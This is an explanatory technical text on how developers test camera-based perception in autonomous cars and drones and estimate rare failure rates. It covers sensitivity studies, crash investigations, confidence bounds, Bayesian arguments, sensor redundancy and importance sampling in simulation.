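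The experts also outlined the affected areas, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the images. The share of pixels with a wrong result was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the higher rate came from the experts' choice of areas. Because every expert used the checklist, the experiment does not show that they would have found fewer difficult areas without it. It also tested distance measurement by older algorithms, not pedestrian detection by a neural network.

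### How the main mechanisms show in data

An ordinary test set consists of images held back from the same collection as the training data, and an evaluator scores the system's output on each image separately. This kind of test reveals some failure mechanisms much better than others.

| Mechanism | How it shows in the data | Visible in an ordinary test set? |
|---|---|---|
| Glare and fog | Misses cluster at certain sun angles or in certain weather | Yes, if the set includes these conditions and records them |
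| Occlusion | Detection starts closer to the object | Yes, if labels include partly hidden objects |
| Rare objects | Misses or changing classes for a few unusual objects | Seldom, because there are too few examples |
| Unfamiliar places | Results get worse in a new town or country | No, if all the images come from the same places |
| Gaps and errors in labels | The detector disagrees with the labels or repeats their mistakes | Random errors often, systematic ones hardly ever |
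| Unstable output | Scores jump between neighbouring frames | No, because the evaluator scores images separately |
| Deliberate attacks | Sudden misses of an object that people easily recognise | No, unless someone adds attacked images |

Failures on rare objects are hard to find partly because test sets contain so few of those objects. If an object appears in one image in 10,000, a test set of 5,000 independent images has a 61% chance of not containing it. Even if it appears once, a miss changes the overall recall too little for anyone to notice.

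Tests can miss failures in unfamiliar places when developers split their data carelessly. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the detector can succeed because it was trained on almost the same image. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* therefore requires that test data not be correlated with training data. A practical way to do this is to reserve all the images from some towns or, for the drone, some airfields for testing.

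Label errors are harder to discover when they are consistent. Suppose the people who label the images skip every pedestrian behind a fence. The network learns to ignore these pedestrians, and this counts as correct on a test set labelled by the same rule. The developer can find the problem only by having someone else relabel a sample. Instruments can leave similar gaps. In KITTI, Zendel and colleagues had true distances for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those inside the outlined hazards, because reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces also disturb the laser scanner that measured the distances. The test therefore covered less of the areas where the algorithms had most difficulty.

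Deliberate attacks differ from the other mechanisms because an adversary chooses the image. They can design paint or a printed patch for a road sign that misleads a detector while a driver still recognises the sign. Random samples of ordinary traffic provide very little information about this risk, and even if one attack fails, a better one may succeed.

### A sensitivity study with a stop sign

In February 2026, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an experiment on several of these mechanisms, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They tested five detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. The researchers combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun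 height and sun direction with four levels of occlusion, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A further 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added obstacles and altered signs.

At each distance they averaged the detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. To pass, a run's average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay above 0.75. Even if four detectors score 0.9, the run fails if the fifth misses the sign, because the average is only 0.72.

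Fog and a low sun had the largest effect of the weather factors. Scores were lower at greater distances, and occlusion delayed detection. The table lists some of the runs the researchers describe, including two with a real test car.

| Run | Conditions | Average score at the stopping distance | Where the average reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 30 mph | Clear; parked ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | Closer than 13.55 m |
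| Simulated, 30 mph | Night, heavy rain; same ambulance | Almost 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Simulated, 30 mph | Full cloud and rain, fog, low sun; tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | 19.55 m, then lost until about 8 m |
| Simulated, 30 mph | Clear; colour, contrast and texture of the sign altered | 0.40 | About 8 m (lasting) |
| Simulated, 30 mph | Dense fog, low sun; altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |
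| Real, 10 mph | Person hides part of the sign | Above 0.75 (at 6 m) | 28 m, lost at 10 m, regained at 7 m |
| Real, 25 mph | Person hides part of the sign | 0 (at 19 m) | About 13 m |

At the stopping distance, the detectors did far worse with an ambulance in clear weather than with a tree in rain and fog. A developer therefore can't rank conditions by how bad the weather looks, because which part of the object is hidden, and for how long, matters at least as much.

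In the real run at 10 mph, the average fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m from the sign, although the detectors had recognised the sign for the previous 16 m or so. A test that scored each image separately would count mostly successes here. The short gap could still be dangerous if the planner cancels braking when the detectors lose the sign.

The real run at 25 mph is more worrying because all five detectors missed the sign until the car was too close to stop comfortably. Developers sometimes use disagreement between models as a warning of unreliable perception. The standard deviation is 0.36 when four detectors score 0.9 and one scores 0, but it is 0 when all five score 0, just as it would be if all five were certain of the sign. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat a low average score with little disagreement as an indication of systemic failure. This works in a test,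 where the researchers know there is a sign, but on the road the detectors would also produce these scores when there was no sign to detect.

The study probably overstates how well the detectors work in rain. Its criterion used the dry-road distance in every simulated scenario, but its own formula gives 50.7 m for a wet road at 30 mph. The results are also limited as evidence about a finished vehicle, because CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur, the detectors had no tracker or radar, and the only target was a stop sign. There were too few real trials to tell whether the higher speed caused the worse result. The study reports individual runs rather than an overall failure rate, so it identifies dangerous combinations but not how common failures are.

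### Differences between pedestrians

Unlike stop signs, which have a standard size and colour, pedestrians differ in ways that affect detection, starting with size. In the street images from the earlier example, an adult 1.75 m tall is about 190 pixels tall at a distance of 22 m, and a child 1.1 m tall is about 120. A detector that needs 140 pixels finds the adult at 30 m but the child only at 19 m. At 30 km/h, the car can stop within 19 m on a dry road, but on a slippery road it needs 3 m more.

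Clothing matters most in the dark. When headlights are the only source of light, the light reaching a person falls with the square of their distance from the car. A coat that reflects 5% of that light has to be a third as far away as one that reflects 45% to look equally bright to the camera. The background can reverse the effect, since a dark coat stands out against snow.

These calculations suggest where miss rates will differ, but they do not replace measurements. Neither the stop-sign study nor the stereo experiment measured misses by age or clothing. A developer who does so has to compare like with like, as these invented figures show:

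| Group | Missed in daylight | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Adults | 5 of 500 (1%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) |

The detector misses children twice as often as adults both in daylight and at night, yet its overall miss rate is lower for children because most of them were encountered in daylight, when it misses fewer people. Distance, occlusion and clothing can distort comparisons in the same way, so the evaluator has to record all of them for each encounter. Dividing the encounters by each added condition quickly reduces the number in each group. The 12% miss rate for children at night, for example, is based on only 12 misses.

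### What field reports add

Some triggering conditions are discovered only after a system is in use. On 21 September 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into comma.ai. The company sells a device that owners add to their cars to run openpilot, open-source software that helps control steering and speed while the driver supervises. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers an estimated 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and four of the five injured 11 others.

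NHTSA drew these cases from crash reports that companies must file under a standing order, a consumer complaint and information from the police. Five crashes involving the same kind of obstacle suggest a condition worth testing, whereas a single crash into a stopped vehicle could have many explanations. The similarity is partly a result of selection, though, because investigators group crashes that look alike.

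NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", according to Lambert. Its statement that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles is a suspicion from an early review, and could mean either that perception missed the vehicles or that the software detected them and failed to brake. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) notes that the agency has not determined that there was a design defect and still has to establish which hardware and software were running in each crash.

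Some of the cars may have been running modified software. In a fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Infobae reports that the Toyota was using FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. If that version behaves differently, the crash is weaker evidence about comma.ai's own release. The company's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its adaptive cruise control, so this condition was already known.

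A completed investigation can support firmer statements. The NTSB investigated a 2024 crash in San Antonio in which a Ford with partial driving automation struck a stationary Honda, and it established from the Ford's records that the car was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. NHTSA's inquiry into openpilot is a preliminary evaluation, which the agency can upgrade to an engineering analysis, as it did with Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes.

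Developers can test how a vision system responds to stopped vehicles without waiting for a crash. The reports already suggest varying the type of stopped vehicle, its lights, its position in the lane and the approach speed. They do not provide a failure rate, because nobody reports when a car stops properly behind a stationary vehicle.

### Judging whether the search is complete

The simplest measure of completeness is the share of listed conditions that the tests include, such as the 26% for KITTI. This share can reach 100% while dangerous combinations of conditions remain untested. Ten conditions with three levels each produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Even with a shorter list, Vassilev and colleagues were limited in how finely they could vary each factor.

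One compromise is to test every pair of levels from different conditions at least once. The ten conditions have 405 such pairs, and every scenario contains 45 of them, so fewer than 20 well-chosen scenarios can include them all. This would catch a failure that needs only two conditions, such as fog and a low sun, but could easily miss one that needs three, such as night, heavy rain and a parked ambulance. Developers can add random combinations and search more closely around those that gave poor results. They can also give more weight to hazards with severe consequences, as *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* notes in its discussion of CV-HAZOP. Even then, passing a scenario covers only one version of its conditions, and moving the ambulance half a metre may hide a different part of the sign.

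The second measure is the rate at which new types of failure still appear. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into types, 12 of which have occurred exactly once. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. If the testers reach 1,000 failures and only five types have occurred exactly once, the estimate falls to 0.5%.

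This estimate holds only if future failures arise in the same way as the recorded ones. Testers can't use a summer of driving in one city to estimate failures in its first snowfall. The estimate also depends on how broadly they define a type. If they count all glare as one type, the search looks more complete than if they separate low sun, wet roads and underpasses. The estimate covers how often new types will appear, but not how much harm they will do. A condition that occurs on average once in ten million kilometres has about a 90% chance of being absent from a million kilometres of driving, and it could still kill someone. Retraining the network or replacing the camera can also create new failures, so the testers have to start a new count after each such change.

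## Estimating the failure rate from test data and operation

Even a developer who knows that fog and a low sun make the detector fail has to count misses in a sample of encounters to estimate how many pedestrians the car will miss in a year. The estimate has to allow for chance, which matters a great deal when failures are rare. For example, a car that misses one pedestrian in 100 will usually pass ten tests in a row.

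### Confidence bounds

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p, and the encounters are independent. It gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can reject every value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n test encounters, the *upper confidence bound* on its failure probability per encounter, p, is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After 100 encounters without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95%, and 3/n gives 3%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

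The 95% means that if many developers tested their systems this way, at most 5% of them would calculate a bound below their own system's true failure rate. It does not mean that a particular car has a 95% probability of being good enough, because calculating that probability requires some belief about the car before the test.

If the detector misses k pedestrians, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

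Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. When p is small, the solution is again a constant divided by n. The table applies this result to the target from the earlier braking example, one miss in 10,000 encounters.

| Misses in the test | Bound | Encounters needed to show 10⁻⁴ | Observed miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 0 |
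| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 | 0.21 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 | 0.39 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 169,600 | 0.59 × 10⁻⁴ |

The observed rate always has to be well below the target, so a good car may still fail the short test. A car whose true rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of getting through the test's 30,000 encounters without a miss, and one whose true rate is a tenth of the target still fails about a quarter of the time.

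Small groups have wide bounds for the same reason. In the earlier comparison of pedestrians, the detector missed 12 of 100 children at night. The upper bound on the miss rate is about 19%.

The developer has to choose the test length in advance. Suppose the plan is to stop at 30,000 encounters but, after a single miss, to continue to 47,400 and use the second row of the table. A car with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that figure.

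### From encounters to hours and miles

At one encounter in 100 hours, 30,000 encounters take three million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 3.4 years. Moving the test to a busy city wouldn't help. The car would meet a pedestrian every hour, but the permitted miss probability would also be 100 times smaller, and the two changes cancel out:

hours = 3 × probability of harm / crash limit = 3 × 0.1 / 10⁻⁷ = 3 million

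Testing the crash limit by counting serious crashes would take 30 million hours. Counting misses would take a tenth as long, but only because the example assumes that one miss in ten causes serious harm, so the saving is no more certain than that assumption.

The best-known calculation of this kind counts deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, start from the US rate for human drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

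n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% is much harder, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Less severe events are more common, so they are easier to test. With 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million and 1.6 million failure-free miles. But a car that avoids minor crashes does not necessarily avoid fatal ones, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries. A large commercial fleet can eventually cover hundreds of millions of miles, but other people must share the road with it before that evidence exists.

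Developers can collect encounters faster by staging them, selecting recordings that contain pedestrians, or running accelerated simulations. Each of these methods changes the mix of encounters, so the measured failure rate no longer applies directly to ordinary driving.

### Why a million frames are not a million tests

A camera that takes ten images a second produces a million images in 28 hours. If the detector made no mistakes on them and the images were independent, the bound would be three misses in a million. The images are not independent, because consecutive ones show the same coat against the same wall.

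Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of images, m is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. A ρ of 0 means the results are uncorrelated, and a ρ of 1 means all the images in an encounter succeed or fail together. With 2,000 encounters of 500 images each and ρ = 0.9, the divisor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 450.1, so the million images carry about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.0003% to 0.14%.

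If the correlation stayed the same, doubling the frame rate would add another million images but raise the effective sample size by less than one, so the developer needs more encounters instead.

Encounters can be correlated as well. Suppose the 2,000 encounters come from 20 drives of 100 encounters each, and weather and surroundings create a correlation of only 0.05 within a drive. The same formula then reduces the 2,000 encounters to about 340 effective encounters, and the bound after a test without misses rises to 0.9%. Such a test can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same, but results from an earlier version of the detector can give a rough value. The cautious choice is to treat each drive as one unit, which leaves only 20 units.

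### When the test differs from operation

A test set rarely contains day, night and fog in the proportions that the car will meet. If the developer knows those proportions, the overall miss rate is a weighted sum:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each w is a condition's share of encounters in operation, and each p is the miss rate in that condition. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Test encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Share of operation |
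|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Night | 1,900 | 19 | 1% | 45% |
| Fog | 100 | 0 | 0% | 5% |

Dividing misses by encounters gives 0.27%. The weighted rate is 0.5%, nearly twice as high, because the test contained too few encounters at night. Fog adds nothing to this estimate because the test recorded no misses in 100 encounters in fog, but that only shows that the miss rate in fog is below 3%. If fog makes up 5% of operation, it could add up to 0.15 percentage points, which is 15 times the target of 10⁻⁴. If the test omits a condition that makes up 1% of operation, the data would be consistent with a miss every time it occurs, which would add 1 percentage point.

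The developer also needs evidence for the weights. Recordings that nobody has filtered for interesting scenes can provide it, but the weights change when the service moves to another city or runs through its first winter. Weighting also works only if the encounters within each condition are typical of it, so a hundred recordings of thin morning mist would not represent fog in general.

### Errors in the reference labels

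Evaluators compare the detector's output with labels from people or other instruments. At a target miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the detector should miss no more than three times in 30,000 encounters, so even very good labels can contain more errors than the detector is allowed to make.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 has a label for a pedestrian who isn't there. The detector correctly reports nothing, and the evaluator wrongly counts 30 misses. This is easy to fix, since someone can check all 30. Now suppose the labellers overlook a real pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000. Those 30 encounters are missing from the sample. The pedestrians in them are presumably hard to see, so the detector may well miss some of them too. If it misses six, its true miss rate is at least twice the target, even though the test shows no misses.

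A developer who reviews only the apparent failures will correct the labeling errors that make the system look worse but miss those that make it look better. To find the missed errors, someone else has to relabel a random sample, preferably with the help of data from another sensor.

### Scoring drones by encounter

In 2021 Amazon's drone delivery division publicly released its Airborne Object Tracking dataset and held a challenge that scored trackers by encounter. The dataset contains about 5,000 sequences of roughly two minutes each, recorded by cameras on aircraft that flew planned encounters with other aircraft at various distances and angles. The organisers ranked the trackers by the share of encounters they detected, with a limit of 0.5 false alarms per hour. To get credit for an encounter, a tracker had to follow the other aircraft for at least three seconds, normally before it came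 within 300 m.

This ranking counted each false track as one false alarm, however many images it lasted. A second ranking counted the false detections in each image separately and allowed 0.0005 per image, which is 18 an hour at ten images a second. Both limits can be reasonable because one bird or cloud edge can cause false detections in many successive images but only one unnecessary manoeuvre.

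Ordinary testing can show whether a drone meets targets of this kind. To show that a camera detects at least 90% of aircraft in time, as JARUS asks at its medium level, a developer needs 29 independent encounters without a miss, or 76 with three misses. Six hours without a false alarm are enough to show a false alarm rate below 0.5 per hour.

Encounters with a few aircraft flying planned routes do not represent those with all the gliders, helicopters and light aircraft that a delivery drone may meet. The deadline is also too late for some drones. At the closing speed of 70 m/s in the earlier example, an aircraft 300 m away arrives in just over four seconds, but the drone in that example needed 20.

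Later work extended the range. In 2022, a group at Carnegie Mellon University published AirTrack, a system that beat earlier methods on Amazon's data. The group also flew it against real aircraft and reported a tracking probability above 95% at distances up to 700 m. That is half the 1,400 m in the example, so AirTrack would suit a slower encounter or a drone that can get out of the way faster.

### The limits of testing

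No realistic amount of testing is enough to measure the lowest failure rates. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which covers aircraft and other systems in which a software failure can kill. If the requirement is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is then 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

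Reliability growth models account for the faults that developers fix during testing. They fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it to the current version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as six bugs were fixed. If the curve continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were fixed. But finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

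Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different route. They ask what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. For example, after three million hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next three million is 50%. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year would reach three million hours in its first year.

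Littlewood and Strigini also show that debugging improves reliability less and less as it continues. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that often cause failures appear early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures, and removing any one of them lowers the failure rate only slightly.

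A faulty repair can make the program worse than before, by an unknown amount, and retraining a neural network carries the same risk.

Other evidence, such as a company's record on earlier systems, gives only limited confidence. Suppose a company has used the same development process on eight systems, and all eight were as reliable as required. With no prior opinion about how often the process succeeds, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the next system succeeds at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance that it falls short.

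These arguments are strongest for requirements like those in aviation. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ moderate. The illustrative crash limit for the car is 10⁻⁷ per hour, exactly on the boundary between the two. Demonstrating that the car meets it would take 30 million hours, which is possible for a large fleet in service but hardly possible before release. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours.

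### Adding prior confidence

Both the RAND calculation and the 3/n rule leave out what the developer knows before the first mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes this knowledge through Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author defends this starting point by arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking plenty of precautions, and that these justify some confidence in it.

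Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, and few engineers could justify one. When a test contains no failures, the shape of that distribution can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate X is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor p_l that no vehicle can beat because, for example, tyres burst:

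Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Many distributions fit these two statements. Zhao and colleagues prove which of them gives the lowest confidence in a claim that X is at most p, where p is higher than ε. If the test has no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on the goal itself and the remaining 1 − θ practically at p, on the wrong side. The vehicle then either just meets the goal or just breaks the claim, and these two possibilities are as hard to tell apart as the prior allows. After n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is

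θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

In their main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is one hundredth of p. The table includes their results for θ = 10% and 90%. The other entries follow from the same formula. Those for the braking car assume a claim of 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter and a goal of 10⁻⁵.

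| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 57,100 |
| 50% | 273 million | 32,700 |
| 90% | 69 million | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| None used (3/n rule) | 275 million | 30,000 |

Strong prior confidence shortens the test to about a quarter of its former length because most of the required 95% confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the stricter goal needs the 69 million miles only to raise that confidence to 95%, and one who is already 95% sure needs no test driving at all.

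The method therefore depends on a well-justified value of θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means because it contains no learned component. The confidence would come from the share of earlier, similarly verified systems that had no safety faults in long operation. This is a sensible source, but the backup must still detect when the car needs to stop. If it uses the same camera as the main system, verifying its code adds little confidence that it will detect a pedestrian.

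The conservative method becomes much stricter when failures occur. Kalra and Paddock also estimated that a fleet must drive about five billion miles to show that it is 20% better than human drivers when some deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths over that distance. With that many deaths and a prior confidence of 90%, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles.

It can also carry evidence over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is at least as safe. The new version then needs to drive about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original requirement. Being 99% sure is hard to justify for a retrained network.

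All these results assume that miles are independent and carry the same risk, which did not hold for images. Zhao and colleagues left correlated failures for future work. They also advise against using a falling number of disengagements, occasions when a human takes over from the software, as a substitute for crash data. Nervous drivers intervene when nothing is wrong. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and miss real dangers, so the number can fall without the car becoming safer.

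### Combining robustness with the operational profile

Some of the missing prior evidence could come from inside the perception system. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues estimate how likely a classifier is to misclassify a random input in operation. They combine the *operational profile* (how often each kind of input occurs in use) with *local robustness* (how well the classifier handles small changes to an input).

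In outline, the model divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell it estimates the probability that an input in operation falls there and the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The failure probability is the sum of the products:

failure probability = Σ (probability of the cell × share misclassified in the cell)

If three cells cover 70%, 29% and 1% of operation and have error rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 5%, the overall error rate is about 0.054%, and the rarest cell contributes more than nine-tenths of it. An ordinary test of 100 images would contain about one image from that cell. Testing many variations of that image gives a much better estimate of the cell's error rate, which is the main attraction of the approach.

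The approach assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same correct class. Dong and colleagues limit the size of the cells to make this plausible. It also assumes that the operational profile is accurate, since an error in the weight of the 1% cell would change the result almost proportionally. For camera images, both the cells and their weights are hard to define because an image has millions of pixels and most combinations of pixel values never occur. Variations of one image are also related to one another, so a thousand slightly altered images of one pedestrian can show whether the classifier is stable around that image, but not how it would classify an unphotographed pedestrian in a wheelchair.

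Dong and colleagues tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Their model covers only classification, so a developer would have to extend it before using it for a detector that can miss an object entirely.

### Learning from disagreement between sensors

Labelling accounts for much of the cost of testing. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) consider it nearly impossible to prove better-than-human driving by direct statistical testing, because this would take more labelled data than is technically and economically feasible at present. Redundant sensors can reduce the amount of labelled data needed, especially if they fail independently.

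*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) models a vehicle whose perception fails when more than half of its sensors make an unacceptable error. If three independent sensors each miss a pedestrian with probability p, at least two miss with probability 3p² − 2p³. To keep this below 10⁻⁴, each sensor may miss at most about one pedestrian in 170. Showing that one sensor meets this limit takes about 520 encounters without a miss, while testing the whole system against its own limit takes 30,000. Berk and colleagues find such sensor tests feasible when the sensors' errors depend only weakly on one another. If something hides the pedestrian from all three sensors in one encounter in 1,000, the system's failure rate is at least ten times the target, however good the sensors are otherwise.

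The same sensors can also help estimate error rates where no labels exist. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019), Berk's group infers these rates from the pattern of agreement between sensors. Hui and Walter published the idea in 1980 to estimate the accuracy of medical diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison, according to *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of lane-keeping systems.

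If three sensors err independently, a developer can calculate their miss rates and false-alarm rates from how often each pattern of answers occurs. Three sensors that each report "object" or "no object" can produce eight patterns. The shares of these patterns add up to one, so they provide seven independent numbers. That is enough to solve for the seven unknowns: how often an object is present, plus a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each sensor. Two sensors provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so the developer would need further information.

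With three sensors, the solution uses all the data, so none is left to test the independence assumption. A simpler calculation shows how much that assumption can matter. Suppose there are 10,000 pedestrians, of whom the camera misses 500 and radar misses 1,000. Neither sensor produces false detections, and the developer uses radar as the reference.

| | Errors independent | Errors linked |
|---|---|---|
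| Pedestrians that both sensors miss | 50 | 400 |
| Pedestrians that radar finds | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Of these, missed by the camera | 450 | 100 |
| Estimated camera miss rate | 5% | 1.1% |
| True camera miss rate | 5% | 5% |

When the errors are linked, the estimate is less than a quarter of the true rate. The recordings contain no sign of the 400 pedestrians that both sensors miss.

In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) checked the 2019 method on real data from an area that five sensors could all see. The estimates did not exactly match the rates calculated from labelled data, but they were of the same order of magnitude. That is accurate enough to find a sensor that performs far worse than expected, but not to decide whether a system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 or one in 3,000.

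Five sensors produce 32 patterns, which leaves some data for modelling linked errors, and statisticians have extended the medical method to do this. The developer still has to choose a statistical model, and according to *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, the main challenge is checking whether that model is appropriate without reference labels. Measuring the dependence directly would bring back the original testing problem, as Littlewood and Strigini observed about redundant software. The developer would again need about 30,000 encounters with reliable labels to show that all the sensors together miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000.

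## Estimating rare failures by simulation

Simulating encounters is cheaper than waiting for them on the road. For each run, a simulator draws the conditions at random (the pedestrian's speed, the light, the error in a measured distance), lets the vehicle's software respond and records whether the vehicle crashes. Nobody gets hurt, and a thousand computers can run simulations at once. But estimating the rate of very rare failures still takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the developer's assumptions about how often each condition occurs and what the camera would see.

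### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. If the true failure probability is P and the N runs are independent, the relative standard error (the typical error as a share of P) is

√((1 − P)/(P·N)) ≈ 1/√(P·N)

Estimating a failure probability P to within about 10% takes about 100 failures. N runs produce P·N failures on average, so at P = 10⁻⁶ the estimate needs 10⁸ runs. If each run takes a minute, this would take one processor 190 years and a thousand processors ten weeks, and the developer has to start again after every change to the software. By the 3/n rule, three million runs without a failure would show that P is below 10⁻⁶, but they would give the developer no failures to study and little evidence of whether P is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸.

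### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in operation and q(x) their probability in the simulation. Each failure then counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x):

estimate = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · fail(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose dense fog with a low sun occurs in one in 10,000 pedestrian encounters, and the developer simulates it in half of 20,000 runs.

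| Conditions | Share of operation | Share of runs | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, low sun | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 10,000 | 100 |
| All others | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 10,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs.

That 10% covers only the failures in fog. A single failure in the other conditions would add 2/20,000 = 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, making it about 100 times as high. The 10,000 runs without a failure in those conditions rule out only rates above about three in 10,000, so the estimate of 10⁻⁶ is sound only if the developer already has good reason to believe that nearly all failures happen in fog.

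The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, if the simulation can reach every condition in which a failure is possible (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). If the simulation rarely visits one failure region, most individual estimates will still be too low.

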